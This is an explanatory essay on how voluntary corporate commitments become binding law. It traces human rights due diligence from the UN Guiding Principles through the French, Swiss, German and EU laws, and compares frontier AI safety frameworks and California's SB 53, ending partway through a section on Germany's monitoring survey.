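# How voluntary corporate commitments become binding law: from human rights due diligence to frontier AI safety pledges

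## What does it mean for a voluntary commitment to become binding?

A voluntary corporate commitment is a company's public promise to meet a standard that the law does not require it to meet. Companies make such promises about carbon emissions, sweatshops and, since 2023, the dangers of advanced AI. Many of these commitments remain voluntary, but some become statutes enforced through fines and lawsuits. Lawyers call it "hardening" when a nonbinding standard gains full or partial legal force.

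Human rights in supply chains are one well-documented case. In 2011 the UN Human Rights Council endorsed a non-binding standard calling on companies to look for and address abuses linked to their business. France wrote a version of it into law in 2017, and Germany and Norway followed. The European Union adopted a directive in 2024, then cut it back in 2026. A more recent case involves frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several have published rules for handling severe risks from their models, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have since drawn on those rules.

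### Soft law, hard law and the ground between

Soft law consists of rules or standards that state how actors should behave but that nobody can enforce as law. A pollution limit in a statute, enforced by a regulator and the courts, is hard law. The difference is one of degree, and *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) identifies three dimensions along which rules can vary.

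- **Obligation:** the rule legally binds the actor, so that others can judge its conduct by legal procedures and in legal argument.
- **Precision:** the rule defines without ambiguity what it requires, permits or forbids.
- **Delegation:** third parties such as courts, arbitrators or agencies have authority to interpret and apply the rule, to settle disputes and sometimes to make further rules.

A rule can score high on one dimension and low on another. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere was binding and quite precise, but it gave outside bodies almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security in Europe, was moderately precise and expressly non-binding. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits "conspiracies in restraint of trade". That phrase is imprecise, but the statute is hard law by any ordinary measure because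 courts and agencies have spent more than a century working out what the phrase covers.

Vagueness is most harmful when no independent party interprets the commitment. Abbott and colleagues observed that in much of international relations, the actors who interpret a vague norm are the same ones it is meant to govern. The same is true of a company that interprets its own code of conduct.

A commitment can also harden on one dimension at a time. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer bound its parties to little more than general aims. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol added precise rules, still without much delegation. Commitments can also soften, as they did when the world went from fixed to floating exchange rates.

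None of this measures how strict a rule is or whether anyone obeys it. A binding duty can require very little, and a declaration can have the same wording as a treaty without any legal force. Abbott and colleagues deliberately left strictness and compliance out of their definition so that researchers could ask whether making a rule more legal changes behaviour.

### The UN Guiding Principles

The standard behind the supply-chain laws is the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), 31 principles with commentary that the political scientist John Ruggie drafted. They have three parts, usually called pillars. First, states have a duty to protect people against human rights abuse by third parties, including companies, through legislation, investigation and the courts. Second, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, which means avoiding harm to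 people's rights and addressing any harm in which they are involved. Third, people who suffer abuse should have access to an effective remedy, from a court or another complaints process.

The UN Guiding Principles deliberately give states a "duty" and companies a "responsibility". The state's duty restates existing international law, while the company's responsibility rests on what society expects of business, as Macchi and Bright (2020) explain in *Hardening Soft Law*. The Principles expressly create no new obligations in international law. *The Impact of the UN Guiding Principles on Business Attitudes to Observing Human Rights* (2021) calls this arrangement "institutionalized voluntarism". The label fits, but the same article adds that the Principles, while binding no company themselves, envisage national laws that would. Their commentary urges states to consider "a smart mix of measures",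 both mandatory and voluntary.

### Due diligence in one shirt company

Human rights due diligence is a company's continuing process of finding, preventing, tracking and reporting the human rights harm linked to its business. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies, divides this process into six steps, which *Towards Mandatory Human Rights Due Diligence* (Lafarre and Rombouts, 2022) sets out. Tarn, an invented example, is a company that sells shirts in Europe. It runs its own warehouse and buys from forty sewing factories, whose cloth comes from mills that nobody at Tarn has visited.

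1. **Adopt a policy.** Tarn's board approves a public commitment to human rights and makes named managers responsible for it. It also changes how it pays its buyers, because a buyer whose bonus depends only on low prices will work against the policy.

2. **Look for harm.** Tarn cannot examine every mill and cotton farm at once, so it starts where the danger to people, as opposed to the danger to Tarn, is most severe. It talks to workers and unions. In its own warehouse it learns that managers punish staff who join a union. At one sewing factory, staff work illegal overtime because Tarn keeps changing its orders days before shipment. At a spinning mill, migrants are working off recruitment debts that they have no hope of repaying.

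3. **Act.** What Tarn should do depends on its part in the harm. It causes the abuse in the warehouse and must stop it. It contributes to the overtime, so it must fix its ordering and press the factory to improve. It did nothing to bring about the debt bondage, but its shirts link it directly to the mill, and there it should use its leverage, meaning its power to change another firm's conduct. A customer that takes two per cent of a mill's yarn has little leverage, and may need to join forces with other buyers. If that fails, Tarn should consider leaving, after weighing what its departure would do to the workers.

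4. **Track.** Tarn checks overtime records and interviews workers again to see whether anything has changed.

5. **Communicate.** It publishes enough for outsiders to judge whether its response was adequate.

6. **Remedy.** Tarn owes redress to the warehouse staff and must help to put right the harm to the sewing workers. The Principles do not require it to compensate the migrants at the mill, since it neither caused nor contributed to their situation.

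Then the process starts again. A company's category in the third step can also change. Macchi and Bright cite advice from the UN human rights office that a company that stays with an abusive supplier and fails over time to take reasonable steps could eventually be considered to be contributing to the abuse. If Tarn did nothing about the mill for long enough, it might owe the migrants a remedy after all.

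### A frontier safety framework, step by step

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published document on how it will assess and manage severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. The example here is biological weapons, because most of the twelve frameworks cover them.

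1. **Name the severe risks.** Besides help with biological weapons, the most common entries are cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself.

2. **Set capability thresholds.** A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of July 2026, is a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential.

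3. **Test.** The developer might compare the model's answers with those of experts, or measure how much further novices get with its help. The testers have to draw out everything the model can do, since a half-hearted test would leave a dangerous model below the threshold. Seven of the twelve frameworks dealt with this problem.

4. **Apply safeguards.** Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Others restrict what users can get from it, for instance through filters that block dangerous requests.

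5. **Decide.** The developer releases the model, holds it back or stops developing it. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine frameworks and for halting development in eight.

6. **Publish.** Companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks in the Seoul commitments of May 2024, whose text appears in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

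A frontier developer's framework resembles Tarn's six steps, but Tarn cannot choose what counts as harm. The Guiding Principles define it by reference to the International Bill of Human Rights and the core labour conventions. A frontier developer chooses which risks to cover and sets its own thresholds. Meta's framework covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Google DeepMind's also covers harmful manipulation and misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Both companies could therefore follow their frameworks fully and still guard against different risks.

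Frameworks also differ in how firmly they commit the companies that write them, sometimes within a single document. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary. It separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It has also made some commitments that apply only if it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. Treaty drafters have long used this device, which Abbott and colleagues call a contingent obligation. Their example is the UN climate convention, under which states must act on greenhouse gases, but only after considering their own priorities and circumstances.

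### Four routes to legal force

**A statute adapts the standard.** This is the most visible route. The French law of 2017 took it for due diligence, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes the frontier frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The OECD (2026) points out that legislators need discretion to turn a voluntary standard into legal requirements, because they must balance legal certainty against flexibility. The Guiding Principles apply to every company and its entire supply chain, but the French law applies only to large companies. Beyond the corporate group, it covers only suppliers and subcontractors with whom those companies have an "established commercial relationship", so Tarn's mill might well fall outside it.

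**A court can use a voluntary standard to define reasonable care.** Many legal systems already hold people liable for harm they cause through carelessness, and judges have to decide what a careful company would have done. They can base that decision on a widely accepted standard without new legislation. Macchi and Bright endorse the argument that due diligence could serve as the test of fault when a company's supplier causes the harm. The commentary to the Guiding Principles states that due diligence should help companies against legal claims by showing that they took every reasonable step, but that they should not expect it to absolve them automatically. This route is slow and depends on somebody suing.

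**A contract incorporates the standard.** The Guiding Principles are not binding by themselves, but *From soft law to the hard edge of business* (Botsford, 2023) notes that two parties can write them into a contract. Tarn could make its human rights policy a term of every purchase order. According to the OECD, Swiss rules on conflict minerals and child labour and the EU's batteries regulation now require companies to put their policies into contracts with direct suppliers. A government that buys AI services could likewise require the developer to follow its own safety framework. The weakness is that a contract normally gives rights only to the parties. If the factory breaks Tarn's policy, Tarn can sue the factory, but a worker who was hurt usually cannot sue on that contract.

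**A regulator accepts a code as proof of compliance.** The statute sets a general duty, and a company can use a recognised code or certificate to show that it has met that duty. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice works roughly like this for developers under the AI Act. In supply chains, the EU directive as adopted in 2024 provided for guidance on how companies should assess whether an industry scheme was suitable. This approach gives businesses certainty, but there is a risk that they will obtain a certificate instead of doing the work it is meant to certify. The OECD's *The role of sustainability initiatives in mandatory due diligence* warns governments against relying too heavily on such schemes and against creating "de facto safe harbours from liability", in which membership alone protects a company from claims.

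### To report, to take care, or to achieve a result

Whether a commitment is binding and what it requires the company to do are separate questions. Tarn's spinning mill shows how much can depend on the second.

Under a duty to report, Tarn must publish what it has done about forced labour, but it may report that it has done nothing. Britain's Modern Slavery Act of 2015 imposes this duty on companies with a turnover of at least £36 million. A minister can ask a court to order a company to publish a missing statement, but none had done so when Macchi and Bright wrote. Nobody assesses under the Act whether the steps in a statement are adequate.

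A duty to act with care requires Tarn to take reasonable steps. If it takes them, it has complied, even if the bondage continues. In a 2023 interview with Botsford, the lawyer Christian Ritz described the German supply-chain act as a "best efforts" obligation rather than a guarantee. Macchi and Bright insist, however, that due diligence is more than a box-ticking exercise and that a company cannot prolong it indefinitely without seeing change. This brings a duty of care closer to the next category than the phrase "best efforts" suggests.

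A company cannot meet a duty to achieve a result through effort alone. The OECD, which mapped 21 due diligence laws in 2026, found that some product and trade rules require a company to demonstrate "no or negligible risk" of, for example, forced labour or deforestation. The company's due diligence then serves as evidence that it meets this standard. If Tarn cannot show that its yarn does, it cannot sell the shirts, even if it has tried everything.

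AI commitments cover the same range. Publishing a framework counts as reporting, while testing a model and matching safeguards to the danger counts as care. Companies go further in one part of the Seoul text and promise a result. They undertake not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds, though they set those thresholds themselves and no court can enforce the promise.

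SB 53 fits none of the three categories neatly. The statute, as quoted by METR, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. Publishing is a reporting duty, but the duty to comply makes the company's own promises legally binding, whatever they are, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. Anthropic's July 2026 policy already leaves SB 53's requirements to separate compliance documents.

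The ratings below are rough, and they concern legal form, not effect.

| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Main duty on the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Guiding Principles (2011) | Low | Medium: clear steps, flexible content | Low | Care |
| UK Modern Slavery Act (2015) | High | Low | Low | Report |
| French vigilance law (2017) | High | Low | High: courts can issue orders and award damages | Care, with a published plan |
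| Frontier safety frameworks (to July 2026) | Low | Varies by company | Low: outside reviewers at most | Mostly care |
| California SB 53 (2025) | High | Low: developers set their own thresholds | Medium: the state attorney general can seek penalties | Report, and follow its own framework |

The French law and SB 53 are more alike than their subjects suggest. Both require a company to write a plan and leave much of the content to the company. They differ in who can challenge the plan. In France, a person harmed by a company can ask a judge to decide whether its vigilance was adequate, and over time these rulings can clarify what the statute leaves vague.

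## How did campaigners get due diligence written into law?

Governments tried twice at the United Nations to write rules for multinational companies before they agreed on the Guiding Principles. Bright, Santos Duarte and Pacheco, in *Human Rights Due Diligence*, trace the first attempt to the 1970s, when a new UN centre began work on a code of conduct. States never adopted the code, and the project ended in 1992. The second attempt came in 2003, when a UN sub-commission of experts proposed the "Norms", a draft that would have placed extensive human rights obligations directly on companies. Many governments feared it would harm their economic development, and the Commission on Human Rights, where governments voted, did not approve it.

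John Ruggie took over the problem in 2005 as the UN Secretary-General's special representative. He had been the main architect of the Global Compact, a UN scheme in which companies endorse ten principles and the heaviest penalty is removal from the list of members. Ruggie expected a treaty to be slow to negotiate and hard to enforce. After the Norms failed, he chose a non-binding text, which he thought would work sooner and prepare the ground for later legislation. He published a framework in 2008, and in 2011 the Human Rights Council unanimously endorsed the Guiding Principles he developed from it.

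This compromise gave campaigners a definition of due diligence that governments and many large companies had publicly accepted, but no rule they could enforce. Mind the Gap, an NGO project on corporate accountability, describes a common strategy of winning a voluntary standard first and then campaigning to make it law.

Governments could also cite the voluntary standard as a reason to go no further, which could have stalled the strategy. In June 2014 the Human Rights Council voted by 20 to 14, with 13 abstentions, to start work on a binding treaty for multinationals. France voted against, explaining that it preferred states to legislate at home. In the French parliamentary report *Rapport sur la proposition de loi relative au devoir de vigilance*, the Green deputy Auroi (2015) argued for a bill on the grounds that this preference made a national law all the more urgent.

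### Rana Plaza and the Bangladesh Accord

Rana Plaza, a building in Dhaka that housed clothing workshops, collapsed on 24 April 2013, killing 1,134 people. Cracks had appeared the day before, but an instruction to evacuate had no effect. Searchers found traces of French brands in the rubble. The retailers Camaïeu and Auchan paid compensation after NGOs campaigned for it, according to Evans's *Overcoming the Global Despondency Trap* (2019), which draws on interviews with 148 campaigners, politicians, business representatives and others across Europe.

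The quickest binding response was a contract, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which clothing brands signed in May 2013 with Bangladeshi unions and two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI. NGOs signed as witnesses. The brands, eventually more than 200, accepted independent inspections of their suppliers' factories and publication of the results. They also had to make sure the factories could afford the repairs. If a brand broke its promises, the unions could take it to arbitration and then ask a court in its home country to enforce the award.

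Supply-chain contracts usually give workers no rights of their own. The Accord avoided this weakness because the workers' unions were parties to it. But it covered only fire and building safety in one country, and only for brands that chose to sign.

Outrage over Rana Plaza did not produce a statute by itself either. The Dutch and German governments responded with voluntary partnerships between companies, unions and NGOs. France nearly settled for voluntary measures too. Its trade minister, Nicole Bricq, asked the French body that promotes the OECD's guidelines for advice and endorsed all its recommendations, which included voluntary due diligence and independent audits. The matter could have ended there, as Evans remarks, but a group of French campaigners had already drafted a bill.

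### The French bill and the people behind it

Evans names five young women as the core of the campaign:

- Mathilde Dupré, of the Catholic development charity CCFD-Terre Solidaire
- Sabine Gagnier, of Amnesty International France
- Nayla Ajaltouni, of Éthique sur l'étiquette, which campaigns on working conditions in supply chains
- Juliette Renaud, of Friends of the Earth
- Sandra Cossart, of Sherpa, an organisation that brings lawsuits over economic crime

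Campaigners wrote their draft in 2012 and deliberately based it on the Guiding Principles to draw on their legitimacy. The NGOs put the idea to the candidates in that year's French presidential election. In April, a few weeks before he won, François Hollande said he wanted the law to make parent companies responsible for environmental and health damage caused by their foreign subsidiaries.

Campaigners worked with parliament through an informal circle led by three deputies, Danielle Auroi and the Socialists Dominique Potier and Philippe Noguès. NGOs, trade unions and academics took part. Potier (2019), in *La loi sur le devoir de vigilance*, credits the academics with making the proposal a legal solution rather than a mere declaration. The circle held hearings and conferences, and invited lawyers who represented Bangladeshi textile workers. One participant told Evans that 300 people came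 to hear a lawyer from Dhaka. Eventually all four left-wing groups in the National Assembly tabled the same bill.

The NGOs also brought evidence from particular cases, including some they had lost. Campaign groups had filed criminal complaints in France against Auchan, over the gap between its ethical promises and its link to the Rana Plaza affair, and against Samsung, over alleged forced and child labour in Chinese factories. Prosecutors dropped both complaints in January 2015, while a committee of the Assembly was discussing the bill. Sherpa and its allies immediately said that parliament must pass the law without delay.

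French law at the time made such cases very hard to win. Each company in a corporate group is a separate legal person and answers only for its own faults. To get compensation from the parent company, a victim had to prove that the parent was at fault and that its fault had caused the victim harm. But the people running the factory worked for another company, sometimes one that had since gone bankrupt.

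### Who should have to prove the fault?

The campaigners proposed reversing the burden of proof. Suppose Tarn, the invented shirt company, were French and a fire in one of its sewing factories killed workers. Under the original bill, a court would have presumed Tarn was at fault unless the company proved that it had taken the measures reasonably within its power to prevent the harm. The workers' families would not have needed to obtain Tarn's audit reports and internal emails to show what it had failed to do.

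Auroi presented this as a middle course. A commission of jurists had suggested in 2005 that a parent company should be liable for damage caused by its subsidiaries, even if the parent was not at fault. A working group at France's highest civil court objected that holding companies might leave the country, and Auroi agreed. Her bill let a careful company defend itself, applied only to serious harm, and took account of each company's power and means.

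The Greens used their reserved day in the parliamentary calendar, 29 January 2015, to force the bill's first debate, but the majority sent it back to committee. Potier recalls that the bill's supporters agreed to this on condition that they could write a new version with the government, which they tabled on 11 February.

The new version dropped the reversed burden of proof and the criminal provisions, and explanations of why differ by source. *Avis sur la proposition de loi relative au devoir de vigilance* (Bardy, 2015), a committee opinion in favour of the new bill, acknowledges that victims find it extremely difficult to prove a failure of vigilance without access to a company's documents. But it objects that reversing the burden of proof would weaken French companies abroad, and that the first bill dealt only with harm that had already happened. *The French Law on Duty of Care* (Cossart,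 Chaplier and Beau de Lomenie, 2017) attributes the changes mainly to intense business lobbying. Cossart, Chaplier and Beau de Lomenie all worked for organisations that had campaigned for the law, but Evans also found that the economy ministry had prepared a counter-proposal that followed the employers' advice. The legal worries and the lobbying probably reinforced each other.

In return the campaigners gained the vigilance plan. The original bill made due diligence a defence that a company would raise after somebody had been hurt. The new bill required large companies to write a plan and carry it out, and a court could step in before any harm occurred. This was arguably closer to the Guiding Principles, which treat due diligence as a continuing process. But it was worse for the families in the example, who would now have to prove that Tarn's vigilance was inadequate and that proper vigilance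 would have prevented the deaths.

In a less visible change, Bardy's committee extended the bill to more suppliers. The February text covered only those over which a company had "determining influence". Bardy pointed out that this would have excluded the workshops at Rana Plaza, because each foreign buyer accounted for only a small part of a workshop's sales. The committee replaced this test with an "established commercial relationship", and the final act kept that wording.

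### Two more years in parliament

The Assembly passed the new bill on 30 March 2015, but the Senate, where the right had a majority, rejected it in November. Time was short because an election was due in 2017. Just before Christmas, Potier wrote to President Hollande asking for a vote, and 164 members of parliament signed the letter in less than two days. Hollande wrote at the bottom of the list of signatories that it was "a lot of people".

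The bill returned to the Assembly in March 2016. That October the Senate proposed instead that large companies publish information about their main risks and precautions, much as a 2014 EU directive on non-financial reporting already required. They would face no fines or special liability rule. The Assembly's deputies refused to replace the bill's duty of care with a duty to report, and negotiations between the two chambers failed on 2 November.

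Evans also attributes the outcome partly to luck, because a sympathetic minister happened to be appointed. Potier likewise writes that the economy minister took charge of the final stage, when NGO experts and officials negotiated the last version of the text together. The Assembly adopted it on 21 February 2017, in one of the last sittings before the election.

Evans argues that the campaigners persisted for so long because they had reasons to expect success, while their counterparts elsewhere were in a "despondency trap". Dutch, Swedish and Finnish campaigners told her that they too had wanted legislation in the early 2010s. Because they saw no country that had passed such a law, they put their effort into voluntary schemes, which made a law even less likely. British NGOs praised the weak Modern Slavery Act, and their praise helped the government present it as leadership.

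French campaigners had several reasons for optimism, including a centre-left government and a public used to the state solving problems. In a survey taken just before Rana Plaza, 65% of French respondents saw globalisation as a threat, compared with 36% in Germany and 25% in the Netherlands. Evans's account of why campaigners in other countries held back is persuasive, but it is harder to show that hope caused the French success, because people who have won tend to remember having been hopeful. Evans tried to correct for this by checking the interviews against press reports and parliamentary debates from the time.

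### What the opponents argued

AFEP, which represents France's largest companies, and MEDEF, the main business federation, led the opposition. They had easy access to ministers. Evans reproduces a note from AFEP's president to Emmanuel Macron, then economy minister, which began "Dear Emmanuel" and called the bill "just unreasonable".

Their main argument was that a French law would burden French companies but not their foreign competitors, so investment and jobs would go elsewhere. Auroi replied that this amounted to admitting that French companies competed by violating human rights. That was a good debating point but an incomplete answer, because a company with a spotless record would still have to pay for audits and legal advice that its foreign rivals could skip. Bardy gave the more practical answer that the law would cover only very large companies, about three quarters of which already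 had to report on social and environmental matters.

*Rapport sur la proposition de loi relative au devoir de vigilance* (Frassa, 2017) sets out the Senate majority's case against the law in more detail. The majority argued that parent companies would have to meddle in the management of legally independent subsidiaries and suppliers, and that NGOs, some of them foreign, could use the French courts against a company over damage by a supplier three or four steps down the chain. Smaller French firms would face higher costs as large customers passed new obligations on to them in contracts. The majority also argued that the law would not improve conditions in developing countries. Frassa gave no estimate of the costs and complained that nobody else had produced one.

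Potier took most seriously the objection that the European Union should act instead. He agreed that the EU was the right level for regulating international trade, but thought that governments mostly used the point as an excuse to do nothing. Auroi argued that Europe would not move until a member state had gone first. She pointed to France's own rules on social and environmental reporting, which came before the EU directive of 2014. European NGOs used the same example in Germanwatch's *Joint statement in support of the French corporate duty of vigilance law*, recalling that French business had fought those rules too.

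### The act, and the fines it lost

*LOI no 2017-399 du 27 mars 2017 relative au devoir de vigilance* (2017) applied to companies that, for two consecutive financial years, had at least 5,000 employees in France or at least 10,000 worldwide, counting subsidiaries in both cases. Such a company had to publish a vigilance plan and carry it out. The plan had to cover serious harm to human rights, health, safety and the environment, whether it arose from the company itself, the companies it controlled, or suppliers and subcontractors with which it had an established commercial relationship. The act required five things of the plan:

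1. a map that identifies, analyses and ranks the risks;
2. regular assessments of subsidiaries, subcontractors and suppliers;
3. suitable action to reduce risks and prevent serious harm;
4. a system for raising alerts, set up in consultation with trade unions;
5. a way of monitoring whether the measures work.

Anyone with a legitimate interest could give a company formal notice to comply. If the company had not complied after three months, a court could order it to, with a penalty that grew until it did. A company that failed to comply also had to pay compensation for any damage a proper plan would have prevented.

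The bill parliament passed also allowed fines of up to €10 million for a missing or deficient plan and up to €30 million where harm resulted. At least 120 right-wing members of parliament challenged the whole text before the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws before they take effect. Sherpa and eight other NGOs submitted a brief defending the bill, one of several interventions listed in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Réactions à la loi sur le devoir de vigilance des entreprises*.

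On 23 March 2017 the Council struck out the fines and kept almost everything else. A fine is a punishment, and the French constitution requires parliament to define punishable conduct precisely. Terms such as "reasonable vigilance measures", and the broad reference to human rights and fundamental freedoms, were too imprecise. But they were clear enough for civil liability, which in France rests on a very general principle that people must repair the harm they cause through their fault.

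The ruling showed a drawback of basing statutes on soft law. Flexible wording had helped the Guiding Principles win unanimous support, and Bardy had reassured companies that the bill merely formalised standards they already knew. That flexibility now prevented the state from fining them. With no fines and no regulator, enforcement depended on whether unions, NGOs or victims were willing to sue. The authorities did not publish a list of the companies covered, and Potier was still asking for one nearly three years after the vote.

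### Germany took a different route

German campaigners faced a similar employers' lobby but relied more on official evidence and on allies in business. *The devil is in the detail*, by Mason, Partzsch and Kramarz, reviews research on how the coalition combined stories of abuse with the results of a government survey, which showed that voluntary due diligence was failing. After the results came out, the coalition found new allies among companies, notably carmakers, and among conservative politicians who had opposed a law. The 2021 statute was narrower than campaigners had hoped. It required companies to analyse the risks at their direct suppliers each year, but at indirect suppliers only when there was clear evidence of possible violations.

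The two laws also reflect different ideas of what the Guiding Principles required. *Foreign corporate accountability* (Gustafsson, Schilling-Vacaflor and Lenschow, 2023) identifies three competing interpretations in the French and German debates, centred on the state, on markets, and on governance shared among many actors. Mason and colleagues connect the French act, with its civil liability, to a tradition of strong state intervention. Germany, where the state more often encourages companies to cooperate, gave enforcement to a federal agency that both advises and penalises companies.

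People from the producing countries had little part in this process. Bangladeshi lawyers spoke in Paris, and Potier traces the idea of the French law to the NGOs' work with partners in the global South, but Mason and colleagues conclude that governments, producers and civil society groups in those countries were largely absent when the rules took shape. Their absence matters because they may be in the best position to monitor whether companies comply, and because issues important to them, such as land rights, can drop out of the law.

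### Switzerland: a majority that was not enough

Swiss campaigners could bypass parliament, since citizens can propose a constitutional amendment and put it to a national vote. Swiss Review's *No liability regulations for Swiss multinationals* reports that 120 relief agencies backed their Responsible Business Initiative, along with churches and environmental and human rights groups. The campaigners made the opposite compromise from the French, keeping the reversed burden of proof but limiting liability to subsidiaries and other companies under a Swiss firm's economic control. One of the initiative's main proponents told Evans that including all suppliers would have killed it "in the egg".

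Businesses disagreed about how strict the law should be. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NGO coalition launches Responsible Business Initiative*, nine mid-sized business associations and companies such as Nestlé supported a compromise in parliament with broad due diligence duties and some liability. The campaigners promised to withdraw their initiative if the compromise passed. The main business federation, economiesuisse, and the right-wing and conservative parties supported a weaker version, which parliament chose.

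So the initiative went to a vote on 29 November 2020 and won 50.7% of the vote. A constitutional amendment also needs a majority of the cantons, but the initiative carried only nine of 26. Because some cantons have half a vote, these counted as 8.5 of the 12 votes it needed (Hogan Lovells, *Responsible Business Initiative narrowly rejected despite gaining 50.7% of popular vote*).

After the Responsible Business Initiative failed at the ballot box, Parliament's weaker version took effect automatically. Davis Plüss (2020), in *Responsible business initiative rejected at the ballot box*, says it required companies to report on human rights and the environment, but to carry out due diligence only on child labour and certain minerals. It created no new liability for harm abroad. In *Vote on Responsible Business Initiative* (2020), the business federation economiesuisse welcomed the result, arguing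 that Switzerland had avoided the risk of acting alone and now had rules in line with other countries'.

Swiss campaigners had arguably persuaded more of the public than French campaigners, whose bill became law while most voters paid no attention. The Swiss lost because their constitution gives small rural cantons the same weight as large urban ones. The French campaigners never had to win a popular vote, and the French constitution lets the National Assembly decide when the two chambers disagree.

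### Why some companies asked for a law

Only the companies that follow a voluntary standard bear its cost. Auroi noted in 2015 that some French companies already wanted parliament to require everyone to take the precautions they were taking themselves. A law is attractive to such companies because it imposes the same expense on less careful competitors.

Potier also observed that after 2017, French companies that had opposed the law stopped asking for its repeal and argued for extending the duty across Europe. Now that they were subject to the law, the unequal treatment they had complained about gave them a reason to want their German and Dutch rivals under the same rules.

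The timing suggests that business support may have achieved less by itself than it appears. German carmakers began to support a law after the government's survey had weakened the case for voluntary measures. Nestlé backed a compromise when the alternative was a popular vote on a stricter text. In both countries, companies offered support when legislation had become a serious prospect, and they favoured a milder law than campaigners wanted. Their support was still valuable because it allowed politicians to vote for a law without appearing hostile to business.

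### From Paris to Brussels

The French act changed what campaigners elsewhere thought possible. By Evans's count, it helped inspire 13 campaigns or parliamentary motions for strict legislation in Europe. The Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Is Mandatory Human Rights and Environmental Due Diligence a Paper Tiger* credits the act with preparing the way for the European Commission's proposal.

The Commission first needed evidence that voluntary practice was falling short. In a study it published in early 2020, just over a third of responding companies said they carried out due diligence on all their human rights and environmental impacts. Most of those doing any due diligence looked only at their direct suppliers. The respondents had chosen to take part, so practice among companies generally was probably worse. That April the justice commissioner, Didier Reynders, promised legislation.

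The European Parliament cannot formally propose a law, but it can ask the Commission to do so. On 10 March 2021 it voted by 504 to 79, with 112 abstentions, to request a due diligence law. It annexed its own draft directive to the resolution, according to Le Club des juristes, a French legal think tank. In February 2022 the Commission proposed a law that included civil liability. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement in December 2023.

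The EU's due diligence directive almost failed in early 2024, when the Free Democrats, the smallest party in Germany's governing coalition, refused to support it. They considered it too bureaucratic and too great a legal risk for companies. When the coalition parties cannot agree, Germany normally abstains in EU votes. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, because a directive of this kind needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Italy and several other states also withheld their support, and on 28 February the agreement failed to win enough votes.

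The Belgian government, which was chairing the talks, saved the directive by making it apply to fewer companies. The December text had covered EU companies with more than 500 employees and a turnover above €150 million. The new text raised those thresholds to 1,000 employees and €450 million, and dropped the lower thresholds for high-risk industries such as clothing. Member states accepted it on 15 March, and the Parliament approved it on 24 April by 374 votes to 235. The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, or CSDDD, kept its civil liability provisions at that stage. Less than two years later, before any company had to comply, the EU narrowed the directive again through Omnibus I.

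| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2003 | A UN sub-commission puts forward the Norms, which governments later decline to approve |
| 2005 | John Ruggie begins his UN mandate |
| 2011 | The Human Rights Council endorses the Guiding Principles |
| 2012 | French NGOs draft a bill; François Hollande promises a law on parent companies |
| 24 April 2013 | Rana Plaza collapses |
| May 2013 | Brands and unions sign the Bangladesh Accord |
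| 29 January 2015 | The French Assembly sends the first bill back to committee |
| 30 March 2015 | The Assembly passes a new bill without the reversed burden of proof |
| 21 February 2017 | The Assembly adopts the final text |
| 23 March 2017 | The Constitutional Council strikes out the fines |
| 27 March 2017 | The vigilance act becomes law |
| 29 November 2020 | The Swiss initiative wins most voters but too few cantons |
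| 10 March 2021 | The European Parliament asks for a directive and supplies a draft |
| June 2021 | Germany's parliament passes its supply-chain act |
| 23 February 2022 | The Commission proposes the CSDDD |
| 14 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a provisional agreement |
| 28 February 2024 | The agreement fails to win enough member states |
| 15 March 2024 | Member states accept a narrower text |
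| 24 April 2024 | The European Parliament approves it |
| 13 June 2024 | The Parliament and the Council sign the directive |

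## What did measuring and reporting contribute?

When the European Commission published its 2020 study of self-selected companies, Germany was finishing a more careful count. In December 2016, its cabinet had adopted a National Action Plan to put the UN Guiding Principles into practice. Its target was that by 2020, at least half of the companies based in Germany with more than 500 employees would have made due diligence part of how they operate. Companies faced no penalty for ignoring the plan, but if too few complied, the government would consider further action, possibly a law.

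The coalition agreement that the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats signed in March 2018 was firmer. It promised a national law, and German support for an EU-wide one, if a review in 2020 found voluntary commitment "insufficient". It did not repeat the 50% figure, but politicians treated that figure as the test, and much of the argument then moved to how the government should count.

### How the German survey worked

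The foreign ministry hired a consortium led by the audit firm EY. According to the project's final report, the Federal Foreign Office's *Monitoring of the status of implementation of the human rights due diligence* (2020), nobody anywhere had done such monitoring before. The consortium interviewed 30 companies in 2018 to develop a questionnaire, then surveyed random samples in 2019 and 2020, though only the 2020 survey counted towards the target.

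The ministry's German-language interim report, the Auswärtiges Amt's *Monitoring des Umsetzungsstandes der im Nationalen Aktionsplan Wirtschaft und Menschenrechte 2016–2020 beschriebenen* (2020), explains the sampling. Germany had 7,396 companies of the relevant size. The consortium sorted them into six groups, by three size bands and two branches of the economy, and drew 2,254 at random. It needed 363 replies and got 455, a response rate of 20%.

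The questionnaire covered the five elements of due diligence in the action plan:

1. a policy statement on human rights;
2. a procedure for finding actual and potential harm, which the survey called risk analysis;
3. measures to prevent harm, and checks on whether they work;
4. reporting;
5. a grievance mechanism, through which people can complain.

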